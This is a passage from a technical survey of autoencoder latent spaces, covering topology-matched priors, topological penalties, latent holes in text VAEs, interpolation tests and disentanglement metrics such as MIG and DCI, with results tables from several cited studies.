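Van Hulst and colleagues fix the orientation of the latent space with anchors, a few images whose positions in that space the researcher chooses in advance. Training adds to the loss the average squared distance between the anchors' codes and their assigned positions, multiplied by a weight. For a cylinder, one anchor sets the zero of the angle and a second sets the direction in which the angle increases, provided that it is not exactly opposite the first. The interval along the cylinder's length has ends, so it needs no anchor to prevent rotation.

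Anchors are a form of labelling, since someone must know the true angle of each anchor image. Their effect is therefore separate from that of the latent space's shape.

### Results against a Gaussian baseline

The synthetic tests used 2,000 points each from a cylinder, a torus and a Möbius strip. A fixed nonlinear network turned every point into 50 numbers, with a little noise added. Two further tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one, the researchers rotated sixes and sevens through all angles to make 180,000 images. For the other, they shifted threes, fours and sevens horizontally and vertically, with wrap-around at the edges, to make 150,000. The Gaussian VAE always had as many coordinates as its competitors, and the researchers chose β separately for each model so that the KL penalties were roughly equal.

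The researchers use two measures to evaluate the latent space. For the consistency error, they draw a code from the prior, decode it, and pass the result through the VAE again. The error is the difference between the two outputs, and it is large if the prior covers codes that the encoder never uses. The distance error, known as geodesic stress, compares distances between points on the true manifold with distances between their codes, and a perfect score is zero.

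| Data | Consistency: Gaussian | Matched | Matched, anchored | Distance: Gaussian | Matched | Matched, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Torus | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.126 | 0.394 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| Möbius strip | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.100 | 0.327 | 0.294 | 0.067 |
| Rotated digits | 0.117 | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.625 | 0.501 | 0.325 |
| Shifted digits | 0.135 | 0.114 | 0.086 | 0.404 | 0.362 | 0.164 |

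The anchored models beat the Gaussian VAE everywhere in this table, but they used labels that the Gaussian VAE didn't have. Without anchors, matching the latent space's shape to the data cut the distance error by 72% on the cylinder, but by only 20% on the rotated digits and 10% on the shifted ones. For the digits, most of the improvement came from the anchors.

The measure also favours the matched models somewhat. Even a perfect, evenly spaced ring in a flat latent space would have a distance error of about 0.12, because straight lines between codes cut across the ring while the true distances follow it.

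The anchored model improves how the codes are arranged but hardly changes reconstruction. On unseen shifted digits, its reconstruction error was 0.174, compared with 0.173 for the Gaussian VAE.

On the Möbius strip, the unanchored model often moved every height towards ½, discarding that factor. Its training reconstruction error was 0.167, compared with 0.117 for the Gaussian VAE. Its consistency error was still the lowest of the three models, because a model can be consistent without encoding every factor. Anchors prevented this collapse. On the torus, the unanchored model had a worse consistency error than the Gaussian VAE. Van Hulst and colleagues attribute this to the free choice of zero, which they think requires the decoder to handle many orientations at once. That explanation is not fully convincing, because each trained network settles on one orientation.

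Decoded images show the difference more directly. With the style coordinates fixed, the matched models produced recognisable digits at twelve angles around the circle and returned smoothly to the start, but the Gaussian VAE did not. However, the Gaussian VAE had no angle coordinate to vary, so the researchers used an angle computed from two of its three coordinates, even though the model had spread the rotation over all three.

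The researchers varied β from 0.01 to 10 on the synthetic data, with 50 random seeds. On the torus, the matched model reconstructed better than the Gaussian VAE for the same KL penalty at essentially every setting. On the cylinder, and for the anchored model on the Möbius strip, this advantage appeared only when β was above a threshold somewhere below 0.3. Below that threshold, the Gaussian VAE was as good or slightly better. A matched prior therefore helps only if it has some influence on training.

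*Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) applies the idea to larger systems. It uses hyperspherical codes for the internal features of vision transformers, a common type of image network, because a Gaussian prior poorly matches data on a sphere.

### Penalties on an ordinary latent space

Other methods keep the latent space flat and add a loss term that penalizes codes whose topology differs from that of the data. Moor and colleagues introduced the best-known example, the topological autoencoder, in 2020.

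If we join every pair of data points closer than some threshold and gradually raise the threshold, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. Each of these events happens when a particular pair is joined. *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the penalty compares the distances between these critical pairs in the data with the distances between their codes, then does the same for the pairs that are critical in the latent space.

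In *Topological Autoencoders++*, Clémot, Digne and Tierny (2025) prove that when the original penalty is zero, the codes preserve the distances at which clusters merge. They also show that the obvious extension to loops can be zero even when the loops in the data and the codes differ. Their own penalty preserves distances within the triangles that fill each loop. They tested it on 72 photographs of a rubber duck on a turntable, taken five degrees apart, and the codes formed a single loop. The loop was stretched because the duck's outline is similar from the front and the back.

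The loop must also contain the right points. On a twisted ellipse, a competing method that matched only the number and size of loops made a loop of the correct size from the wrong points, and the real loop crossed itself in the latent space.

Sometimes ordinary training leaves little for the penalty to improve. *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026) reports an experiment on data with two loops in which ordinary training already gave a fairly good arrangement, though the best versions of the penalty improved on it.

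Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that no penalty can help if the data does not fit in the latent space. A penalty changes which of the available encoders training tends to produce, but it cannot create a continuous encoder where none exists. Clémot and colleagues illustrate this with points along the lines connecting every pair of five corners in space. Some of those lines must cross when drawn in a plane, so every two-dimensional code introduces false loops.

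The usual solution is to add coordinates. Another is to use several encoders and decoders, each covering one patch of the manifold, like the maps in an atlas. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that each patch then has its own latent space, so a reader must decide which code to use and has no obvious path from one patch to the next. A third approach describes the manifold by equations that its points satisfy, but it provides no codes to interpret.

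### A test in particle physics

The false anomalies that Batson and colleagues found offer a practical test of matched latent spaces. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues, 2025) began with artificial data on a sphere. As in Batson and colleagues' test, an autoencoder with two ordinary latent coordinates failed around one point. Three coordinates were enough, as was a spherical latent space.

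They then combined two spheres into a four-dimensional manifold and placed it in a nine-dimensional space. Ordinary autoencoders with three or four coordinates reconstructed some points badly, even though the three-coordinate network had about 1.4 million parameters. Five coordinates were enough. A latent space made of two spheres also worked, with a network of only about a thousand parameters.

The realistic test used simulated decays of the top quark, a heavy particle. Ordinary decays happen in two steps, so their data lie close to a four-dimensional product of two spheres. The anomalous decays produce three particles at once, and their data fill a five-dimensional sphere. The researchers trained autoencoders on ordinary decays and measured how often an anomalous event had a larger reconstruction error than an ordinary one. This fraction would be 0.5 by chance and 1 with perfect separation.

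| Latent space | Idealised data | After simulated particle showers and event reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary coordinates | 0.845 | 0.694 |
| Four ordinary coordinates | 0.942 | 0.725 |
| Two spheres | 0.947 | 0.732 |
| Five ordinary coordinates | 0.870 | 0.549 |

The number of dimensions mattered far more than the topology. With five coordinates, the network reconstructed ordinary events best, but it also reconstructed the anomalies. Matching the topology raised the score by 0.005 on idealised data and 0.007 on the more realistic data, both less than one standard deviation of the four-coordinate scores across ten runs. It also made the runs on idealised data more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of their scores from 0.0054 to 0.0002.

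### Knowing the shape, and reading the coordinates

All the designs with a built-in shape require someone to know the data's topology in advance. That is realistic for joint angles, particle decays or images that researchers have rotated themselves, but much harder for ordinary photographs. When Pérez Rey and colleagues trained on unmodified MNIST digits, they found little difference between spheres, tori and flat spaces. A three-dimensional flat space had the highest estimated log-likelihood by a small margin.

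Yang (2022), in *unsupervised machine learning for physical concepts*, first estimates the shape of the data by computing its Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. Yang then adds a term to the loss that gives the latent space a matching shape. For a ball between two springs, the positions and speeds form a loop, so the term is |z₁² + z₂² − 1|, which keeps two latent coordinates on a circle. A spare third coordinate stayed near zero, which correctly indicated that the model did not need it.

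Yang concedes that Betti numbers are hard to compute for high-dimensional data and do not identify a shape uniquely. A cylinder and a Möbius strip, for example, both have one piece and one loop. The framework of van Hulst and colleagues does not cover some shapes, including surfaces with several holes. Data in separate pieces generally need a mixture of priors, and the KL penalty then no longer splits cleanly into separate terms.

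Even a latent space that perfectly matches the shape of the data does not determine what each coordinate means. The digits, for example, shift horizontally by an angle θ₁ and vertically by θ₂. The code (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂) is continuous, gives every image its own point on the torus and covers the torus evenly, just as (θ₁, θ₂) does. But a vertical shift changes both coordinates of this code, and changing the second coordinate alone moves the digit diagonally. Anchors can rule out this code because they supply the true shifts of some images.

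## Regions of the latent space that correspond to no data

A latent space can have the right shape for its data and still contain large regions that the encoder never uses. Topology forces some of these gaps, such as the inside of the ring of hearts. Most occur because a VAE's KL penalty compares each input's codes with the prior separately, which doesn't ensure that the codes of all the inputs together fill the space.

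### The aggregated posterior

The aggregated posterior is the distribution of codes for the whole dataset. It is the average of the encoder's distributions over all N inputs:

q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z|xₙ)

Suppose that half the images in a dataset show one particular square, the other half show one particular heart, and the code has a single coordinate. The encoder gives the square μ = −0.98 and the heart μ = 0.98, both with σ = 0.2. The aggregated posterior then has mean 0 and variance 1, like the prior, but it consists of two narrow humps. When someone generates images by drawing codes from the prior, 38% of the codes fall between −0.5 and 0.5, an interval that contains less than 1% of the encoded data.

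A decomposition of the average KL penalty, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, build on, shows how much of the penalty comes from such a mismatch:

average of KL( q(z|xₙ) ‖ p(z) ) = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) + I

Here I is the mutual information between inputs and codes, which measures how much a code reveals about the input it came from. In the example, the average penalty is 1.61 nats. Of this, 0.69 nats (one bit) is the information that distinguishes the square from the heart, and the remaining 0.92 nats is the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. A larger β penalizes both more heavily, so it can bring the aggregated posterior closer to the prior only by reducing the information in the codes, as Saha, Joshi and Whitaker note in *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder* (2023).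 In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, every input's code distribution equals the prior, which removes the gaps but leaves the codes with no information about the inputs.

### What the decoder produces in a gap

For a given encoder and a squared-error loss, Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, derived the best possible decoder:

g(z) = Σ wᵢ(z) xᵢ, where wᵢ(z) = q(z|xᵢ) / Σⱼ q(z|xⱼ)

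The decoder's best output at any code is an average of the training images, weighted by each image's share of the encoder's density at that code. The decoder should therefore reproduce an image at codes the encoder produces only for that image, and blend two images at codes it produces for both. This blending is one reason VAEs produce blurred pictures.

Where no cloud reaches, all the densities in the formula are close to zero, so the decoder's output has almost no effect on the loss. In the example, fewer than two in a million codes sampled during training fall within 0.05 of the centre, compared with 4% of codes sampled from the prior. The decoder's output at the centre is a by-product of how it fits the square on one side and the heart on the other.

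Gaps would not arise if encoders could output distributions of any shape. Rezende and Viola show that a sufficiently flexible VAE can divide the latent space into tiles of equal probability under the prior, one for each training image, but Gaussian clouds cannot form such tiles. In the example, tiling would give the square all the negative codes and the heart all the positive ones, and the mismatch would be zero.

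### Two definitions of a hole

Researchers use the word "hole" in two senses. Xu and colleagues (2020) used it for regions where codes have substantial density under the prior but very little under the aggregated posterior. They score a code by its average negative log-likelihood under the encoder's distributions for the training inputs.

The other definition is a jump in the decoder, where two nearby codes decode to very different outputs. The score is the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the codes. This reverses the ratio that Falorsi and colleagues used to find breaks in encoders.

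*On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (Li, Peng and Lin, 2021) offers a proof that the ratio detects every hole that the density score detects. This cannot hold for every decoder, because if a decoder gradually morphs the square into the heart across the empty centre, there is a gap but no jump. A decoder can also jump where there is no gap, as it does at every border between Rezende and Viola's tiles.

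### Jumps in text models

Li and colleagues searched for decoder jumps in VAEs that generate sentences. They trained five types of VAE, each with a 32-dimensional latent space, on four collections of text. Yelp, Yahoo and SNLI (which is based on photo captions) had 100,000 training examples each, and the fourth collection had 1.13 million sentences from Wikipedia. Searching all 32 dimensions is infeasible.

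1. Encode the training sentences and use principal component analysis to find the eight directions in which the codes vary most.
2. Choose a small eight-dimensional cube that contains eight of the encoded sentences.
3. From a random point in the cube, move along lines parallel to its edges, in steps of one hundredth of the smallest spread that the encoder gives any training sentence.
4. Decode every step and compute the ratio of output distance to code distance.
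5. Flag a code if its ratio lies more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. Start new lines from the flagged codes, because jumps tend to cluster, and stop after 200.

The search usually took less than five minutes, while earlier methods often needed half an hour to find a single hole. In 50 runs for each of the 20 combinations of model and text, it flagged 10,000 codes per combination.

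Jumps seemed to be everywhere in the latent space. One three-dimensional search of a model trained on Wikipedia found over 200 jumps along only 85 lines, in a cube about 0.1 wide within a latent space more than 5 wide. But the rule for detecting jumps flags codes whose ratios are high compared with the others, so it will find some in almost any decoder. If the ratios followed a bell curve, it would flag about one step in 290, however smooth the decoder was.

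The quality of the decoded sentences gives a better idea of how much the jumps matter. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is higher when a separate language model (here GPT) finds a text less probable. They compared flagged codes with codes one step away, and with the same positions in an untrained VAE. These are the results for the basic VAE:

| Text | Flagged codes | Neighbouring codes | Untrained model |
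|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 428 | 386 | 18,241 |
| Yahoo | 872 | 831 | 18,736 |
| SNLI | 1,569 | 1,529 | 41,247 |
| Wikipedia | 2,443 | 2,357 | 5,377 |

Flagged codes produced worse sentences in all 20 combinations, but only by 1% to 15%. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of them. Models in which the search found jumps faster also tended to produce worse sentences. The correlation was −0.70 or stronger for every collection of text, though each coefficient was calculated from only five models.

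In a model trained on SNLI, one flagged code decoded to "the bridge was an old gentleman", while its neighbour decoded to "a married couple is resting". Both sentences are grammatical, but they are unrelated. This is a bigger problem for someone interpreting the codes than the small rise in perplexity, because they can't tell from a fluent sentence that the meaning has jumped.

Li and colleagues conclude that the holes are not vacant, contrary to what Xu and colleagues had proposed, because the flagged codes decode to far better text than the untrained model produces. This comparison is weak evidence, since a trained decoder has learned English and may produce a passable sentence from a code that carries no information.

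### Matching the aggregated posterior to the prior

Zhang and colleagues found no density mismatch in ordinary text VAEs, because the models had collapsed. The mismatch appeared when they used common methods to counter collapse, such as lowering β. This table shows some of their results for models with 32 coordinates trained on Yahoo. A coordinate is active if it varies with the input, and consistent if its aggregated distribution agrees with the prior.

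| Model | KL penalty (nats) | Information (nats) | Active coordinates | Consistent coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 32 |
| β = 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 3 | 31 |
| β = 0.2 | 30.1 | 9.2 | 22 | 25 |
| β = 0.1 | 83.7 | 9.2 | 32 | 0 |
| DG-VAE | 70.8 | 9.1 | 32 | 32 |

The last row shows their own method, which drops the separate penalty for each sentence and penalizes only the mismatch term of the decomposition, estimated from each batch of training sentences. An encoder can then give every sentence its own precise code, as long as the codes of the batch together resemble the prior. The code carries about 9.1 nats, almost enough to identify one sentence among 10,000. But sentences have a lower log-likelihood when the codes come from the prior, −358.0 against −330.7 for the collapsed VAE.

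A latent space can get a full score for consistency and still have gaps, because the method compares the distributions one coordinate at a time. Suppose the first coordinate is a standard Gaussian and the second is either equal to the first or its negative, with equal probability. Each coordinate then matches the prior perfectly, but all the codes lie on two crossing lines and the rest of the plane is empty.

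Saha and colleagues match all the coordinates to the prior jointly. Their encoder outputs a single code for each image. At each stage of training, they encode a random subset of the images, place a small Gaussian bump on every code, and penalize the KL divergence between the sum of the bumps and the prior. To measure gaps, they rescale the codes to a standard mean and covariance and compute the entropy, which is highest for a Gaussian and is lowered by clusters and gaps. They judge generated images by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance from real images, so lower is better.

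| Images (coordinates) | Entropy: VAE | Matched | Gaussian | FID: VAE | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (16) | 4.71 | 7.56 | 8.00 | 28.8 | 13.3 |
| CelebA faces (64) | 28.88 | 30.96 | 32.00 | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR10 photographs (128) | 29.56 | 55.64 | 64.00 | 147.7 | 90.9 |

Filling gaps does not account for all of this improvement. On MNIST and CIFAR10, the ordinary VAE had also lost some coordinates to posterior collapse. On the faces, for which the researchers report no collapse, image quality improved much less. The bumps are also wide, about half to three quarters of the prior's spread, so both the penalty and the measurement miss narrow gaps.

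Researchers can also change the prior instead of moving the codes. Zhang and colleagues list several flexible priors from earlier work, including mixtures of the encoder's distributions and normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that reshape a Gaussian. Saha and colleagues include a simple related method in their comparison, which trains an autoencoder without a prior and then fits a Gaussian to its codes. This autoencoder's images scored slightly better on all three datasets than those of an adversarial autoencoder, which trains a second network to distinguish codes from draws of the prior and trains the encoder to make them harder to distinguish. Yet its codes had lower entropy, so good samples do not require the closest match to a standard Gaussian.

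A flexible prior may be enough for generating images, because it keeps samples out of the gaps. It is less useful for interpreting codes, because the gaps are still there and a person who moves a slider through the latent space still crosses them.

### Interpolating between lines

Interpolation tests the space between codes more directly. It encodes two inputs and decodes points on the straight line between their codes. The results are hard to judge for photographs, because nobody knows the correct intermediate images. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a dataset in which only the angle of a line varies. Each 32 × 32 pixel image shows a 16-pixel line that starts at the centre. A correct interpolation turns the line steadily from one angle to the other by the shorter route.

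Two scores measure the quality of the decoded frames, and both are zero for a perfect result. The mean distance is the average difference between each decoded frame and the most similar real line image. A high value means that the frames do not look like lines. The smoothness score is the largest turn between successive frames as a share of the total turn, minus the share that equal steps would give. With 11 frames and a total turn of 90 degrees, equal steps are 9 degrees each, or 0.1 of the total. If the line stays still and then turns all 90 degrees at once, the score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

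All the autoencoders had 64 coordinates. The table gives the scores that Berthelot and colleagues report.

| Autoencoder | Mean distance (× 10⁻³) | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.88 | 0.44 |
| With dropout (random removal of code units in training) | 2.85 | 0.74 |
| Denoising | 4.21 | 0.66 |
| VAE | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial | 3.26 | 0.14 |
| VQ-VAE (codes from a fixed-size learned list) | 5.41 | 0.77 |
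| With interpolation penalty | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The VAE drew realistic lines, but their angles did not follow a smooth or short path. The adversarial autoencoder, which matches the aggregated posterior to the prior, rotated the line smoothly but drew it badly in the middle of the path. The autoencoder with dropout produced one line repeatedly and then switched abruptly to the other. The denoising autoencoder often just faded one picture into the other.

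The interpolation penalty in the last row uses a critic, a second network that receives a decoded mixture of two codes and estimates the mixing proportion α. The researchers keep α between 0 and 0.5, because 30% of one code with 70% of another is the same mixture as 70% of the second with 30% of the first. The autoencoder learns to make the critic answer zero, as it would for an unmixed image. Its loss is

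‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ d(x̂)²

where x̂ is the decoded mixture, d(x̂) is the critic's estimate and λ is a weight, here 0.5.

This penalty only rewards realistic frames, so a decoder that jumped from one line to the other would do just as well under it. The loss therefore does not guarantee the smooth turning found in the experiments. The smoothness score divides by the angle that the sequence covers, so a steady turn the long way round also gets a perfect zero, and Berthelot and colleagues occasionally saw the penalized model take such detours. Because the angles form a full circle, no continuous decoder can draw a proper line at every point between every pair of codes.

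### When a gap is correct

Empty space, which all these methods treat as a defect, can carry information. Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, confined a VAE's codes to a bounded region, so even very unusual inputs were necessarily encoded near ordinary ones. The unusual inputs tended to fall into the gaps between the ordinary codes, where a suitable score could detect them.

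A gap can also reflect a real absence of intermediate cases. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov, 2026) studies 301,539 outlines of inkjet droplets, which stretch into threads and break into pieces. A droplet is in either one piece or several, so no valid shape lies in between.

Researchers compared a plain autoencoder with an identical one that had an additional penalty. The penalty uses a graph that connects each droplet outline to its 50 most similar outlines. It pulls the codes of connected outlines together and pushes the codes of other randomly chosen pairs apart. To look for gaps, they linked each code to its nearest neighbours and identified the connected groups. With the penalty, no group contained codes for both whole and broken droplets at any setting they tried. In the plain autoencoder, one group held 95.3% of the codes and mixed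 the two kinds.

The plain autoencoder has fewer gaps in its latent space than the one with the penalty, but it fills the space between its data with copies of an average droplet. When the researchers decoded a regular grid of its codes, about 80% of the outputs were the same nearly circular oval. They also grouped each model's codes into four clusters and measured how well these agreed with groups of similar shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The plain model scored 0.06, and the model with the penalty scored 0.78. The low score may somewhat understate what the plain model had learned, since a plot shows its shape classes as distinct regions joined by thin filaments, which a clustering method can easily divide in the wrong places.

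Better training can fill a gap with correct images if valid intermediate data exist, as they do for the turning line. The droplet's code, however, still jumped at the moment of breakup by 71 to 620 times the usual step between video frames, depending on the strength of the penalty. The setting with the smallest jump produced the least plausible intermediate shapes. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the shapes themselves.

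That conclusion depends on how the researchers measure similarity. Just before a droplet breaks, its neck is extremely thin, so the pictures before and after differ by only a few pixels. The researchers' method for describing outlines requires a single closed curve, so they join separate pieces with a connector of zero width. With this method, the outlines on either side of one breakup were 1.08 radians apart, about as far as two random droplets. They argue that the connector does not cause the gap, because the plain autoencoder received the same outlines and had no gap. But the plain autoencoder was not trained on which outlines are similar, so the connector could still be the cause. The gap represents the data faithfully if similarity depends on the number of pieces, but much less so if it depends on which pixels contain ink.

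The plain autoencoder was also better at predicting missing video frames with five coordinates, with an average error of 0.078 radians against 0.101. Hashemi and colleagues attributed the difference to reconstruction accuracy. Supplying more known frames eventually stopped reducing the error, and the straight path between two neighbouring frames of the same kind added no measurable error. The test therefore mostly measured how accurately each model redraws a droplet.

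### Penalties on distortion and bending

The same study tested a penalty on distortion, which discourages the decoder from stretching the latent space unevenly. Let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each output number changes with each coordinate. The penalty is

‖JᵀJ − cI‖²

where I is the identity matrix and c is an overall scale. When it is zero, a small step of a given length changes the output by the same amount in every direction.

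With five coordinates, this model's reconstruction error was less than half that of the model with the neighbour graph. It also spread its codes more evenly, leaving 78% of the grid far from any data, compared with 98%. But its clusters scored 0.06, no better than the plain autoencoder's, and it predicted missing frames equally well (0.078). The penalty acts at each point separately, so it cannot penalize the model for placing two distant parts of the data next to each other.

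A penalty on bending discourages J from changing between neighbouring codes. Bending is independent of stretching, since rolling a sheet of paper into a tube bends it without stretching it. If both penalties were zero everywhere, the decoder would be a linear map with uniform scaling and could represent only flat data. A bending penalty therefore makes paths straighter but reduces accuracy on curved data.

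### What a smooth interpolation does not prove

Even perfect interpolation does not show that a coordinate stands for a concept. Suppose that we multiply every code by an invertible matrix A and let the decoder undo the multiplication before it draws anything. For any two codes,

A(αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂) = αAz₁ + (1 − α)Az₂

so the straight path between the new codes decodes to exactly the same frames as the old path. Every interpolation score stays the same, but each coordinate may now be a mixture of all the original ones. A code with separate coordinates for a heart's size and position interpolates exactly like the rotated code from the first section, which mixes the two.

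To test whether interpolation is linked to meaning, Berthelot and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier to recognise digits from the codes. On photographs of house numbers, with 256 coordinates, the interpolation penalty raised accuracy from 22.7% to 85.1%. But the adversarial autoencoder, which had the second-best smoothness score on the lines, reached only 70.7% on handwritten digits with 32 coordinates, while a classifier using the raw pixels reached 92.3%. The classifier computes weighted sums of all the coordinates, so even high accuracy shows only that the digit's identity is accessible from the code as a whole, not that any one coordinate represents it.

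## What disentanglement means and how it is measured

To tell whether a single coordinate stands for one property, researchers need a definition of a disentangled code and a way to score real codes against it.

Disentanglement has no widely accepted formal definition, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Informally, changing one factor of variation should change one part of the code, but this doesn't specify what counts as a factor or whether a factor may occupy several coordinates.

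### A definition based on transformations

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from the ways the world can change. Its example is an object that can move horizontally or vertically on a grid and change colour in steps around a colour wheel. If the object leaves the grid at one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. These changes form a group, which means that any two combine into another and each can be undone. The group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

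Let w be a state of this world, f(w) its code and g a transformation. The code is disentangled if it meets two conditions:

1. Every transformation of the world has a matching transformation of the codes, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w).
2. The latent space splits into subspaces, one for each subgroup, and the transformations in a subgroup change only their own subspace.

A subspace can have several coordinates, and its axes can point in any direction, so ring coding meets the definition. On a grid with N columns, column x becomes the pair (cos 2πx/N, sin 2πx/N). Moving the object one column to the right rotates this pair by 360/N degrees and does not change the numbers for vertical position and colour. Rotation is a linear operation, so ring coding also meets a stricter version of the definition, which requires every transformation to act linearly on the codes.

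When Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on such a grid, it gave each of the three properties one coordinate, and a move shifted the code along the matching axis. But the wrap-around was lost, so when an object steps over the edge, its code jumps to the other end of the coordinate. The basic definition allows this break because a one-to-one code always has some matching transformation, even if a discontinuous one. Only the linear version of the definition, or an added requirement of continuity, excludes it.

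The definition also excludes some separations that seem natural, such as splitting rotations in space into one part for each axis. If an arrow points up, along the z axis, a quarter turn about the x axis followed by one about the y axis leaves it pointing along −y. In the opposite order, the same turns leave it pointing along x. Because the order matters, rotations in space do not split into three independent subgroups, so a disentangled code must represent them in a single block.

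A harder problem is that one group can be split into subgroups in several ways. In an earlier example, the code (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂) for digits that shift with wrap-around mixed horizontal and vertical shifts. The same code is disentangled if the chosen subgroups are horizontal and diagonal shifts. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a "natural" decomposition and leave finding it to future work. We can therefore use the definition to check a code against a list of properties, but not to find the list. The definition also fits some factors poorly. In dSprites, a heart at the largest size can't grow, so "make it one step larger" is not a transformation that applies to every image.

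### Independence, sparsity and completeness

Three other properties of codes are easy to confuse with disentanglement.

Coordinates are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the others. The first section's rotated code, (s + h)/√2 and (s − h)/√2, has independent coordinates, but each mixes size with position. Conversely, if the large hearts in a dataset mostly appear on the right, a code with one coordinate for size and one for position is disentangled, but its coordinates are correlated.

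Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, measure dependence by the total correlation, the KL divergence between the aggregated posterior and the product of its separate coordinates:

KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … )

They show that total correlation is one component of the ordinary VAE penalty. In models they trained with extra weight on this component, lower total correlation went with better disentanglement. Low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement in general, since the rotated code has a total correlation of zero.

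A sparse code, in which most numbers are zero for any one input, isn't necessarily disentangled. Suppose a code for the 6 sizes and 32 horizontal positions in dSprites has 192 numbers, one for each combination, and exactly one of them is on for each image. This code is as sparse as possible, but making a heart larger turns one number off and another on, and so does moving it, so the code doesn't separate size from position. The two-number code (size, position) is disentangled, though it hardly ever contains a zero.

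Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, call a code complete if a single coordinate captures each factor, and disentangled if each coordinate captures at most one factor. An angle encoded as a point on a ring is disentangled in this sense but incomplete, because it takes two coordinates. A code that represents each dSprites image only by its index in the file is complete but as entangled as possible, because one number captures every factor.

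### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues' score, the mutual information gap (MIG), is based on how much information each coordinate gives about each factor. The entropy H(v) of a factor v is the uncertainty about its value, so a factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information I(z; v) is how much knowing the coordinate z reduces that uncertainty.

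For each factor, MIG takes the coordinate with the most information, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all K factors:

MIG = (1/K) Σ [ I(z_best; v) − I(z_next; v) ] / H(v)

Here is a factor with 2 bits of entropy and a code with three coordinates:

| Coordinate | Information about the factor (bits) |
|---|---|
| z₁ | 1.6 |
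| z₂ | 0.2 |
| z₃ | 0.1 |

The factor scores (1.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.7. A perfect score of 1 requires one coordinate to determine the factor and the others to carry no information about it. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value to penalize rotated codes, in which several coordinates each hold a good part of the same factor, and codes that store a factor twice.

If a heart can have any of 40 evenly spaced angles, specifying its angle takes 5.3 bits. When the angle is stored as (cos θ, sin θ), either coordinate alone narrows it to at most two candidates, so each carries about 4.4 bits. Together they identify the angle exactly. But because both coordinates carry the same amount of information about the angle, the gap between them is zero and the factor scores 0. Even if size and the two positions had a perfect coordinate each, the average over the four factors would be only 0.75.

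The raw angle from 0 to 360 scores 1. Mutual information ignores the distances between codes, so the break at 0 degrees costs nothing.

MIG therefore measures whether one coordinate is enough to identify a factor and no other coordinate helps. This matters to someone who wants to read one number per concept. Chen and colleagues deliberately built in this requirement because they believe only one coordinate should relate to each factor. Higgins and colleagues reject it, and under their definition the ring's score of 0 is wrong.

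MIG also fails to detect the opposite fault, where one coordinate encodes several factors, because it doesn't measure what else a factor's best coordinate contains. If the file-order code had a second, unused coordinate, the first would determine all five factors and the second none, so the exact MIG would be 1. The estimated MIG may be lower in practice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes sorting each coordinate's values into 20 bins, which would blur the fine steps that encode rotation and position. But the problem does occur in training. *FAVAE* (2019), which applies VAEs to sequences, found that a large β gathered all the factors of a simple dataset into one coordinate and raised MIG. The paper excludes such cases from its results.

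### The DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams use three separate scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They train a regression model to predict each factor from the code and record how much it relies on each coordinate. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of coordinate i for predicting factor j. Dividing each row by its sum gives the shares Pᵢⱼ, which describe how coordinate i divides its importance among the K factors. The coordinate's disentanglement is

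Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ), where H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

With the logarithm to base K, Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With two factors, importance shares of 0.8 and 0.2 already lower Dᵢ to 0.28. The overall score is Σ ρᵢDᵢ, where ρᵢ is the coordinate's share of the total importance in the table, so unused coordinates contribute little.

Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, which show how each factor is divided among the coordinates. Informativeness is the prediction error.

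If a code consists of cos θ, sin θ and size, and a regression relies equally on the first two to predict the angle, disentanglement is 1 and the angle's completeness is 0.37. DCI thus scores separately two properties that MIG combines into a single score of zero. But completeness uses a logarithm whose base is the number of coordinates, so adding seven unused coordinates would raise the angle's completeness from 0.37 to 0.70, even though the angle is encoded in the same way.

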